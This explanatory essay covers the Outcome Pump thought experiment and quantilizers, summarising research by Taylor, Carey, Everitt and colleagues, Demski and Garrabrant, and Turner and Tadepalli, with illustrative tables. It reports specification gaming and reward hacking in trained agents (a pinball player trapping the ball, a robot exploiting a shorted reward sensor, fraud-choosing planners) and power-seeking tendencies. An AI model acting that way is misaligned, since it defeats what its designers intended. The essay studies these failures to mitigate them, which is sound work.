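Yudkowsky's coin already shows the difference. A comment on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a forum post about quantum randomness, notes that some throws almost completely determine how the coin will land, while others leave the result open. Suppose the pump resets time to a moment when the coin is already in the air and its motion has almost settled the result. An onlooker gives heads and tails equal credence. But if the coin is going to land heads, it will do so on nearly every rerun, even with odds of 99 to 1 against heads. Over many such throws, the user will see heads about half the time, not the 1% given by the essay's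 arithmetic.

Suppose that among 1,000 fires that look alike from the street, a crew is already on course to reach the mother in 200 of them. Conditioning the onlooker's credence on success shifts nearly all of it to those 200 fires, much as hearing that a coin fell heads shifted belief toward a biased coin in Lewis's example. Resetting time to the moment the user pressed Enter can't turn one of the other 800 fires into one of these, because a fire engine that was across town at that moment will still be there after the reset. In those 800 fires, the pump can select only from the outcomes that are still physically possible.

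The table gives illustrative figures for a pump that resets time whenever the mother isn't at least 100 meters away at the deadline. The physical-chance rows describe one of the 800 buildings with no help on the way, and assume that tiny disturbances are ten times as likely to cause an explosion as a rescue. "Rescue" includes any way of getting out alive, and "explosion" means one that throws her at least 100 meters. The last column adds a one-in-a-million chance that the scanners wrongly report success.

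| Base measure and deadline | Rescue before conditioning | Explosion before conditioning | Explosion after conditioning, perfect scanners | False reading after conditioning, imperfect scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onlooker's credence, 20 minutes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Onlooker's credence, 5 seconds | 0 | 1 in 24 million | 100% | 96% |
| Physical chance, 20 minutes | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 91% | 99% |
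| Physical chance, 5 seconds | 0 | 1 in 1 trillion | 100% | Over 99.99% |

With a 20-minute deadline and perfect scanners, the onlooker expects an explosion about once in 20,000 uses. If the pump samples physical chance, one building in five has a rescue coming anyway and the other four are like the third row, so explosions happen in about 73% of uses. This figure assumes that explosions are easier than rescues. If rescues were ten times easier than explosions, explosions would still happen in about 7% of uses, more than a thousand times as often as the onlooker expects.

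The softer reset settings make physical chance much less dangerous. In the third row, a pump that resets failures only 99.9% of the time would cause an explosion about once in 100,000 uses, but it would also almost never save anyone in that building.

### Which unlikely route is the easiest?

Readers who think the pump samples physical chance disagree about what it would do. Some have in mind quantum amplitudes, which determine the chance of each result in quantum theory. One guess is that the most likely successful future is the one that disturbs matter the least. A little extra heat in the right place might start a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, but bringing the fire department five minutes earlier seems to need a much larger change.

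Others reply that neurons are tiny compared with the hole a pipe would need to leak dangerously, so a small disturbance in a brain might lead a firefighter to set out earlier or the mother to jump. Even after gas has leaked, something still has to throw her in the right direction. The counterargument is that brains are highly redundant, so changing a decision may mean moving a lot of matter. These are all guesses, and nobody in the argument calculated the probability of any route.

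Corrupted sensors are perhaps the most plausible route, since electronics can turn a small disturbance into a wrong reading. This limit is easy to see in a version of the pump without time travel, where a computer watches the scanners and sets off a bomb that destroys the world if they show that the wish hasn't come true. If every possible result occurs in some branch of reality, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the only survivors are in branches where the scanners report success. Once the wish is about as improbable as a bad reading, many of the survivors will have had faulty scanner readings. In the last three rows of the table, a false reading is by far the most likely result.

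The essay doesn't settle which measure the pump uses. Yudkowsky says that a powerful enough pump might make aliens coincidentally turn up nearby. They would have had to set out long before anyone pressed Enter, so a pump that reruns only the last few minutes couldn't bring them. If futures with a reset never happen at all, the condition might apply to the whole history of the world, including where the fire engines were that morning. The pump would then sample from roughly the credences the user ought to have, given everything they have seen, and base rates would matter again. These can't be the user's actual credences, because the user never thought of the gas main.

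Another response is that if the pump samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution, the problem is the sampler, not the wish. Defenders of the essay accept that description but reply that physics itself is a bizarre, inhuman distribution, as are many others one might sample from. Both sides can be right about the pump, because the same wish with a 20-minute deadline is fairly safe under the first row of the table and very dangerous under the third. The mistake in the base-rate objection is the idea that users can tell whether a wish is safe by how likely it seems to them.

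### How fast quantum randomness reaches everyday events

If quantum randomness could change where a fire crew goes within 20 minutes, physical chance would be more like the onlooker's credence, and the third row would be closer to the first. Thomas Kwa and Oliver Habryka, contributors to the forum LessWrong, came to this issue while arguing over whether Yudkowsky's essay was correct. In January 2024 Kwa posted two narrower questions about it.

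In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?* (2024), Kwa thinks that someone who knew everything about the present except how quantum events will turn out could not name the winner with more than 99.9% confidence. Radioactive decays shift nearby particles by a few nanometers, and chaotic systems amplify such shifts. Disturbances to the weather, for example, double about every four days. Habryka expects large-scale patterns to persist despite this amplification, including many that human forecasters have never noticed.

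At Kwa's rate, a disturbance of one nanometer would take about 200 days to grow to 1,000 kilometers. This is a rough figure because small eddies grow faster than weather systems, but it is well within the four years before the election. In 20 minutes the same disturbance would grow by about 0.24%, too little to help the mother.

Kwa also gives a numerical argument. It assumes that forecasts of the winning margin have a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes and that a tenth of the variance is truly random, which gives the random part a standard deviation of 24 votes. If the predictable factors favor one candidate by 70 votes, chance overturns that lead about 0.18% of the time. Kwa describes the probability as well over 0.1%, which is generous for this case, but across all the leads that the predictable factors might produce, chance would change the winner about 10% of the time. The weak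 point is the assumption that a tenth of the variance is random, which is close to what Habryka disputes.

Most of the replies agree with Kwa. One commenter estimates that two inches of rain in a single strongly Republican county would have cut George W. Bush's lead in Florida in 2000 by 634 votes, more than the 537 he won by. A critic objects that this matters only if the 2028 election is close. Steven Byrnes accounts for this by multiplying a chance of at least 10% that more or less random events decide the election by a chance of at least 1% that different quantum results would change the winner. The result is at least the required 0.1%, and Byrnes's own guess is between 1% and 10%. Another commenter points out that a candidate might die, though Habryka doubts that quantum randomness has much to do with most deaths. Four years does seem long enough for an effect of 0.1%, though that is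 a low threshold and these figures are estimates.

The other question comes from Kwa's *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* (2024), which describes a one-meter cube containing one mole of argon, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, at room temperature. Someone knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom has moved by an angstrom, roughly its own width. The question is whether they can predict which half of the box will contain more atoms 20 seconds later. Kwa thinks they couldn't reach even 51% accuracy, because each atom will have collided with others millions of times. Habryka expects more than 99.999%, because so many atoms should contain some lasting structure.

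One reply to the gas question estimates that the error grows by a factor of at least e every 1/400 of a second, so it reaches its maximum in about a tenth of a second. That makes the paths of individual atoms unpredictable, but the difference between the two halves depends on all the atoms together, and sound waves bouncing between the walls might preserve some of that difference. Another reply suggests a 300-hertz wave with a quality factor (Q, a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away) in the thousands. If that wave accounted for the whole difference, a Q of about 5,400 would be enough for 51% accuracy, while 99.999% would need nearly 40 trillion. Habryka's figure looks out of reach, but Kwa's may be too pessimistic.

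Tiny disturbances scramble the motion of atoms within a fraction of a second and plausibly affect elections over several years, but neither case shows how much they change over the 20 minutes relevant to the pump. Even an unpredictable gas needn't affect where a fire crew goes, because people and organizations correct for small disturbances and colliding atoms don't.

People can also connect everyday events to quantum randomness on purpose. One commenter on the election question used to make ordinary decisions with an app that fetched quantum random numbers. Suppose a fire service used such numbers to dispatch a spare crew, with one chance in 10,000 of sending it to the mother's building in time to save her. This would give the pump a better base measure without changing the wish. With the other figures in the third row unchanged, the chance of an explosion after conditioning would fall from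 91% to 0.01%, and the chance of a false reading from 99% to 1%.

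## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of trusted actions, 2015 to 2019

A user of the Outcome Pump can weaken its selection by choosing softer reset probabilities, but can't choose the measure it selects from. The quantilizer, proposed in 2015 by MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor, lets its designers choose both the strength of selection and the measure. They set q, the top fraction of actions from which the agent samples, and pick a base measure they trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper on the idea, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

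### Definition and cost bound

Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, U(a) the expected utility that the agent assigns to it, and q a number above 0 and no greater than 1. List the actions from the highest U to the lowest, and add up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the cutoff. The q-quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), where

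- Q(a) = P(a)/q if a is above the cutoff
- Q(a) = the probability that remains, if a is the cutoff action
- Q(a) = 0 if a is below the cutoff

Suppose q is 0.01, the best action has a base probability of 0.006, and the second-best has a base probability of 0.02. The quantilizer takes the best action 60% of the time and the second-best 40% of the time. If several actions tie at the cutoff, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

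With q = 1, the agent samples actions directly from the base measure. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that have some base probability.

A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base measure does. For actions above the cutoff, the factor is exactly 1/q. The cutoff action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so the probability that remains for the cutoff action is at most P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that U leaves out, with the single condition that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

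expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling directly from its base measure, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

This is the ratio bound with "the action is in the best fraction q" as the wanted outcome, except that designers fix the probability of this outcome in advance. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore has a selection strength of about 6.6 bits on every task. When a planner conditions on a sales target, its selection strength depends on how hard the target is, which the company may not know.

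If q isn't too small, say 1%, a program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a few thousand actions from the base measure, scoring them and picking one at random from the best 1%. With q at one in a billion, this would take billions of draws, and a faster search might not sample the top fraction in the right proportions. One suggestion is to train the agent against a second system that bets on whether each action came from the agent or from the base measure. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

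### A case with q = 0.01

In the sales example, where one plan in 1,000 is fraudulent, suppose that each fraudulent plan does $10 million of harm that the utility function ignores. With the usual success rates of 2% for honest plans and 90% for fraud, a quantilizer that ranks plans by their chance of reaching the target gives these results:

| q | Share of fraudulent plans | Chance of reaching the target | Expected harm per plan |
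|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.9% | $100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.8% | $1 million |
| 0.001 | 100% | 90% | $10 million |

Fraud ranks highest, so its share rises by the full factor of 1/q in every row. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer commits fraud more than twice as often as the planner that conditions on success, which does so 4.3% of the time. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximizer.

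The comparison changes if honest plans vary in quality. Suppose they still succeed 2% of the time on average, but one honest plan in 50 succeeds 95% of the time and the rest almost never do. Conditioning on success still leads to fraud 4.3% of the time, because that figure depends on honest plans only through their average success rate. The 0.01-quantilizer now draws only from the excellent honest plans, so it reaches the target 95% of the time and never commits fraud. A larger q would be worse on both counts. At q = 0.05, the top fraction includes all the fraudulent plans and many honest plans that almost never succeed, and the agent commits fraud 2% of the time.

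Whether a quantilizer is safer than other methods depends on which actions it ranks highest. It works well when many harmless actions score nearly as high as the harmful ones. If only harmful actions score well, the proxy is bad, and selecting strongly for it by any method will do harm.

### The optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same cost guarantee gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. The guarantee is that the strategy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the average cost under the base measure, whatever the cost function is. The theorem assumes the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base measure is bounded.

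Suppose a strategy S takes some action a with probability greater than P(a)/q. The hidden cost could be 1 for a and 0 for every other action. The expected cost would then be S(a) under S and P(a) under the base measure, a ratio greater than 1/q, so S breaks the guarantee. Every acceptable strategy must therefore keep each action's probability at or below P(a)/q. The strategy that gets the most utility under these limits is a quantilizer, which takes the best action as often as its limit allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

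Designers who know more about which actions cause harm can do better. If the company can recognize fraudulent plans, it should delete them from the base measure before ranking the rest. The theorem concerns the harms left after people remove those they can identify.

### Repeated decisions

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes k independent decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^k times as likely as under the base measure. For example, suppose a fraud takes three steps, each with a base probability of one in 100. Under the base measure, it would happen once in a million tries, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 could commit it every time.

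Taylor illustrates the difference with two games, in each of which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base measure is uniform and q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes the games separately picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. These pairs make up 1/64 of the possible pairs, so each becomes 64 times as likely as under the base measure. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a single decision picks evenly among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so no pair becomes more than eight times as likely. Its average total is lower, about 1.67 instead of 1.875.

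The compounding would be harmless if costs added up across decisions, because the expected cost of each decision, and therefore the total, would be at most 1/q times what it is under the base measure. Taylor gives an example in which this assumption fails badly. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base measure gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million entries it runs the resulting file as a program. The trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base measure. Nobody expects this to happen by accident, but the possibility rules out a general proof that quantilizing each decision separately is safe.

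Designers could instead limit the factor for the whole sequence. If the limit is 100 for ten separate decisions, q must be about 0.63 for each, which leaves the agent little room to improve on the base measure. Treating the ten decisions as one plan allows q = 0.01, but the designers then need a base measure over complete ten-step plans.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose posts from 2018 are in LessWrong's index, worked out a version for agents that move between a finite number of states with known transition probabilities. The hidden cost belongs to the states and adds up over time. A base policy spends a certain share of its time in each state, with later time counting for less if the designers wish. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy that maximizes

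expected reward − η × (the largest factor by which the policy increases the share of time spent in any state)

Here η is the limit on the average hidden cost under the base policy. The largest factor has the same role as 1/q, but it applies to the whole course of behavior and doesn't compound with each step. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy is no longer a simple draw from the top fraction, because an agent can't visit states in arbitrary proportions.

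This doesn't solve the problem in Taylor's trading example, because the guarantee covers only costs that depend on the state. If the state is just the current share price, it doesn't include the dangerous file. If the designers included the whole file in the state, the dangerous file would be extremely rare under the base policy, and the bound would keep it rare. But there would then be more than 2^1,000,000 states, too many for any computer to handle.

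### Base measures with extreme ordinary actions

Another weakness arises if some ordinary actions already have very good or very bad effects. Suppose that one sales plan in 1,000 eventually causes a $10 billion disaster, and that another one in 1,000 prevents such a disaster. People can't tell which plans these are, and the effects cancel out on average, so human planning looks harmless. A very capable agent might tell them apart. If the disasters increase sales, a 0.01-quantilizer could choose disastrous plans 10% of the time and never choose a plan that prevents a disaster.

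The cost bound still holds here. Counting only harm, the average cost is $10 million under the base measure and $1 billion under the quantilizer, exactly 100 times as much. The base measure was acceptable only because of benefits that the quantilizer doesn't preserve, so evidence that people do little net harm isn't enough to show that a quantilizer based on their behavior is safe.

Taylor also proposed "targeted impact" quantilization, which is meant to get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. MIRI describes it as specifying a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. For example, a company might let a planner change its advertising freely but limit its effects on everything else. But changes in advertising affect other things, so designers would have to specify which effects count and trace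 them through the world, and any effect they left off the list would have no limit. The ordinary cost bound is attractive because it doesn't require such a list.

### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer's guarantee holds. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. In Carey's "robust reward problem", the true reward of an action is the sum of two parts:

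true reward = U(a) + I(a)

The agent knows the proxy reward U but not the hidden part I. Demonstrations, usually from people, serve as the base measure, and their average hidden reward is at least −k. This bound reflects the idea that teachers may leave something out of their instructions but shouldn't often get it wrong in their own behavior.

If no action has a hidden reward above some limit c, a q-quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

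(expected proxy reward) − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

The last two terms come from bounding how far each action's hidden reward falls short of c. This shortfall is never negative, so its average under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times its average over the demonstrations. The average over the demonstrations is at most c + k, so the average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Subtracting this from c gives the two terms. In Taylor's original setting, c = 0, so the proxy can overestimate an action but never underestimate it.

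With q = 0.01, every extra unit of c lowers the guarantee by 99 units. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no upper limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Demonstrations could then include terrible actions whose harm is balanced on average by wonderful ones, and an agent that changed their proportions even slightly could do unlimited harm. This result formalizes Taylor's worry about ordinary actions with extreme effects.

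Carey also considers the opposite case, where hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't. A maximizer can then lose no more than the largest possible hidden harm, and an imitator no more than k on average. Depending on the numbers, either the maximizer or the imitator has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them.

The demonstrations must also include every action the agent might take, because they put no limit on how bad an action can be if it never occurs in the base measure. This is a problem for a common way of combining imitation with reward, in which the agent picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of the two. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so the weighted sum offers no protection in the worst case.

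### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each a standard environment with an altered reward:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus one for each time step before the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling, plus distance traveled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers |

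In each task, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy reward found a way to game it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. The one-legged hopper leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between the upper-right bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing by hand, produced the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball demonstrations from a public collection of human play. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared quantilizers at four values of q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01) with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with the reward maximizer, and repeated the quantilizer training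 with five random seeds.

Quantilizers got more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Since imitation also beat the maximizers in those two tasks, their results are better evidence for copying people than for selecting among people's actions.

The results don't follow the theory closely. The theory gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, the one task of the three whose hidden reward has an upper limit, since its penalty can never be positive. Yet quantilizers did best in Hopper, probably because forward lean correlated with true performance in the human demonstrations, so the best 1% by lean were also better at hopping.

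Small samples may be part of the explanation too. The top 1% of the demonstrations comes to about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Four games is very little data for a network that has to learn pinball from pixels. The proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, as it should, but it showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the networks there may not have been meaningfully quantilizing.

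Carey points out that the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, whereas a network only approximates it from samples. The Hopper agent also departed from the definition in how it chose movements. The human players could push each joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone, but the trained agent applied the average of the movements its network predicted, which could be a force that no demonstrator ever used. Neither the theorem nor the 1/q limit therefore strictly applies to this agent, although it is the clearest success for quantilizers.

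### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. In one example, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns to stand there because the broken sensor always reports the maximum reward. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an optimal agent that knows the truth.

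Everitt and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent. For every world, there is a mirror world with the same observed rewards in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. An agent can't tell which of the two it is in, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that only a small fraction f of states have corrupt rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common (for example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more). Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail almost completely, because the agent looks for the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt. Their quantilizing agent instead visits every state, picks one at random from those with an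 observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f. At least a fraction √f of all states are then above it, and at most a fraction f are corrupt, so the agent ends up in a corrupt state with a probability of at most f/√f = √f. Otherwise it gets a reward of at least 1 − √f. Its average regret is therefore at most

1 − (1 − √f)²

If the base measure is uniform over states and a fraction f of them are corrupt, setting q = √f gives a bound on cost. When 0.1% of states are corrupt, q is about 3.2% and the bound is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

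It matters whether the measure is over states or actions. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and every other action leads to the same corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. If there are many actions, an agent that randomizes over them nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there only half the time. Sampling evenly from high-reward policies has the same weakness as randomizing over actions, because a thousand different policies may all get their reward from one broken sensor. For more general environments, Everitt and colleagues therefore require the sampled policies to get their reward from different states. This gives a weaker bound, and they say the procedure is unsuitable for practical use.

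They also tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action and usually takes the best one, while the softmax version chooses more randomly. The figures are average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

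| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds admit the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one. An even choice among them would give average true rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures, but those for one goal are lower, especially at δ = 0.8, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect of an agent that picks one tile and stays there. Quantilizing improved the odds of a good tile, but a single run may still end on the corrupt one.

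Everitt and colleagues also consider a real case of specification gaming, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up 20% of its score could have chosen from a large range of winning strategies. An agent that took over its own reward signal might gain far more, but it might also need many more unusual steps, which would make a random choice of policies unlikely to produce this behavior.

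### The temptation to lower q, and the agents a quantilizer might build

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant find quantilizers appealing because designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular one. They compare the base measure to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A randomly picked apple is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

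They also object that designers have to know how wrong the utility function is on average under the base measure, and that it isn't clear how to estimate this or where a trusted base measure would come from. If the average error is c, a quantilizer overestimates the utility of its chosen action by at most c/q in expectation, so designers who can accept a risk of r should set q to c/r. But lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

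Suppose a planner never underestimates a plan's profit and overestimates it by at most $10,000 on average under the base measure. With some illustrative forecasts, the designers would see this:

| q | Average forecast profit | Largest expected overestimate | Guaranteed average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $10,000 | $0.99 million |
| 0.1 | $3 million | $100,000 | $2.9 million |
| 0.01 | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
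| 0.001 | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |

The best of these settings is q = 0.01, but the forecast is even higher at 0.001. The planner can show designers only the forecast column, because the others depend on the $10,000 figure, an estimate of errors that nobody has found. Designers also have a real reason to lower q, since a quantilizer is bad at tasks that people almost never accomplish. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in ten million tries.

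Demski and Garrabrant also object that when a quantilizer improves itself or builds another agent, nothing in its design favors giving the new agent the same limit. MIRI had given a partial answer in its discussion of satisficers, agents that accept any action above some level of utility. A satisficer might well build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to exceed the required level. A quantilizer will rarely do so if its base measure assigns a very low probability to handing a decision to a maximizer. If that probability is one in a million, the chance that a 0.01-quantilizer does so is at most one in 10,000 per decision.

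If the base measure comes from people, that answer depends on how they behave. Companies already use optimization software to set prices, plan routes and place advertisements. If 1 in 100 human sales plans is to let a sales-maximizing program decide, and these plans have the highest expected sales, a 0.01-quantilizer will always choose one of them.

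## Uniform, human and simplicity-weighted measures, 2015 to 2022

The quantilizer's cost bound helps only if its designers trust the base measure, and Taylor's theorems don't show how to obtain a trusted one. A uniform measure over possible actions is the easiest to write down because it requires no data about people. Fitting a measure to human behavior requires a great deal of data and a decision about which people to include. A simplicity-weighted measure avoids both requirements, but no computer can calculate it exactly, and it may be open to manipulation.

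### The bit budget of a quantilizer

Critics of quantilizers have argued that a q-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that knows the best strategy but has to describe it in at most log2(1/q) bits. That limit is about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary computer text, when q is one in a million.

To see why, let S be the best strategy that fits into n bits, and suppose the base measure gives S a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a modest constant. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) then selects S or a strategy at least as good, because S alone has enough probability to fill the top q fraction.

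The optimizer can also match the quantilizer. A short program can generate a fixed list of strategies that looks like random draws from the base measure, and about one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^−n fraction. With n + 5 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the program, the optimizer can point to any of the first 32 × 2^n strategies. About 32 of these should be in the top fraction. The quantilizer would pick a strategy at random from the top fraction, and the best of the 32 is at least as good on average.

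The critics conclude that quantilizing is just another way to restrict an AI's output, an approach that MIRI had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

The usual reply is that how much a bit of selection achieves depends on the base measure. Nearly all random motor commands make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over them needs an extremely small q to make coffee. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that imitates the best 25% of their attempts succeeds nearly every time, with a selection strength of only 2 bits. In the critics' terms, this is a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can send it two bits.

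The critics also assume a measure under which about one random strategy in 2^n carries out any given n-bit plan. They argue that a random strategy might type a short program into another computer and then switch itself off, so the rest of its bits don't matter. Such a measure makes short plans likely whether or not they are harmful. "Burn down the office" is about as likely as a useful plan of the same length. People hardly ever do it, so a human measure can give it a far lower probability than its length would suggest. The bit-budget argument is therefore a good objection to a uniform measure but a weak one to quantilizers in general.

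### Power-seeking under a uniform measure

A designer who wants a uniform measure must also decide what it should be uniform over, as in Bertrand's paradox about random chords. A quantilizer normally samples actions or plans. One objection to quantilizers instead assumes a measure over all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms, of which even the best 1% are mostly worthless. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

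Turner and Tadepalli's main results are about where an agent ends up. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can end up killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a piece of fruit gets the 10 in four of them. Staying alive is therefore optimal for twice as many of these utility functions as dying is. They count staying alive as seeking power because it leaves more options open.

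The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. It assumes that for every utility function that makes the agent favor A, n different ways of swapping utilities between outcomes make it favor B instead. It also assumes that no two of these swaps, from the same or different starting functions, produce the same new function. Under these assumptions, among all the rearranged versions of any utility function, at least n times as many make the agent favor B as make it favor A. Turner and Tadepalli call such an agent retargetable and extend the result to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

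A quantilizer with a uniform measure over outcomes follows such a rule, because only utility distinguishes one outcome from another. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with any q below 2/3 is more likely to survive than to die under four of the six utility functions, and more likely to die under the other two. Averaged over all six, its chance of survival is 2/3 at every q, including q = 1, where the agent ignores utility. Milder selection doesn't weaken the tendency, because the uniform measure already puts two-thirds of its probability on survival.

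A uniform measure over actions can have the opposite effect. A player at the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions. If four of them were fatal, a uniform choice of action would give a 20% chance of survival. A uniform choice among all the screens the player could see 1,000 steps later would nearly always require surviving and leaving the first room, since a player who does both can reach far more screens.

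The theorem counts all rearrangements of a utility function equally, but people don't choose goals by shuffling utilities, so "most utility functions" needn't include most of those developers would write. The agent must also be able to reach the outcomes in question. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward couldn't make it favor the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable. They also say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that an AI with the right goals could seek power harmlessly.

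A human base measure breaks the symmetry that the theorem relies on. If people very rarely try to seize power, the 1/q limit keeps such attempts rare, no matter how many ways there are to seize power.

### An excellent predictor of one person

The obvious way to build a human measure is to train a model to predict a particular trusted person's actions. But a very good model will predict the next action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

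Suppose a model gives 99.99% probability to the plan that a sales manager is about to write. All other plans share the remaining 0.01%, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks one of them at most 1% of the time. To pick another plan half the time, it would need q = 0.0002, and its expected harm could then be up to 5,000 times that of the base measure.

A poor predictor leaves more actions to choose from, but much of the spread comes from the predictor's lack of information. Suppose the manager would never commit fraud, but a model with little data about her gives fraud a probability of 0.1%. A 0.01-quantilizer based on this model could commit fraud 10% of the time. The cost bound still holds relative to the model's predictions, but it guarantees nothing relative to the manager's actual behavior, which was the reason for trusting the base measure.

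The manager could make herself less predictable by choosing at random, but it isn't clear how she should do this so that the resulting range of plans includes good ones. A more promising reply is that people often miss a plan only because they didn't think of it, not because they judged it bad. A predictor could therefore vary the starting conditions and predict what the manager would have done if the options had come in a different order, if the room had been slightly warmer, or if a random word had just crossed her mind.

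This could produce a useful range of plans, but designers would need different variations for different tasks. For example, changing the temperature is a bad idea if the decision is whether to wear a jacket. The variations also change the meaning of "what the manager would do", because the probabilities now depend partly on which imaginary disturbances someone chose to include.

### Widening the class of people

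Designers can also get more variety by including more people. Someone in a large group will probably have a better idea than the manager, but including more people also adds some who would do harm. The following table uses invented figures for a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks plans by their chance of reaching the sales target. Excellent honest plans succeed 95% of the time, fraud 90% and ordinary honest plans 1%.

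| Whose plans | Excellent plans in the base measure | Fraud in the base measure | Excellent plans after quantilizing | Fraud after quantilizing | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful manager | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.01% | 5.7% |
| The firm's sales staff | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| All professional salespeople | 0.5% | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 57% |
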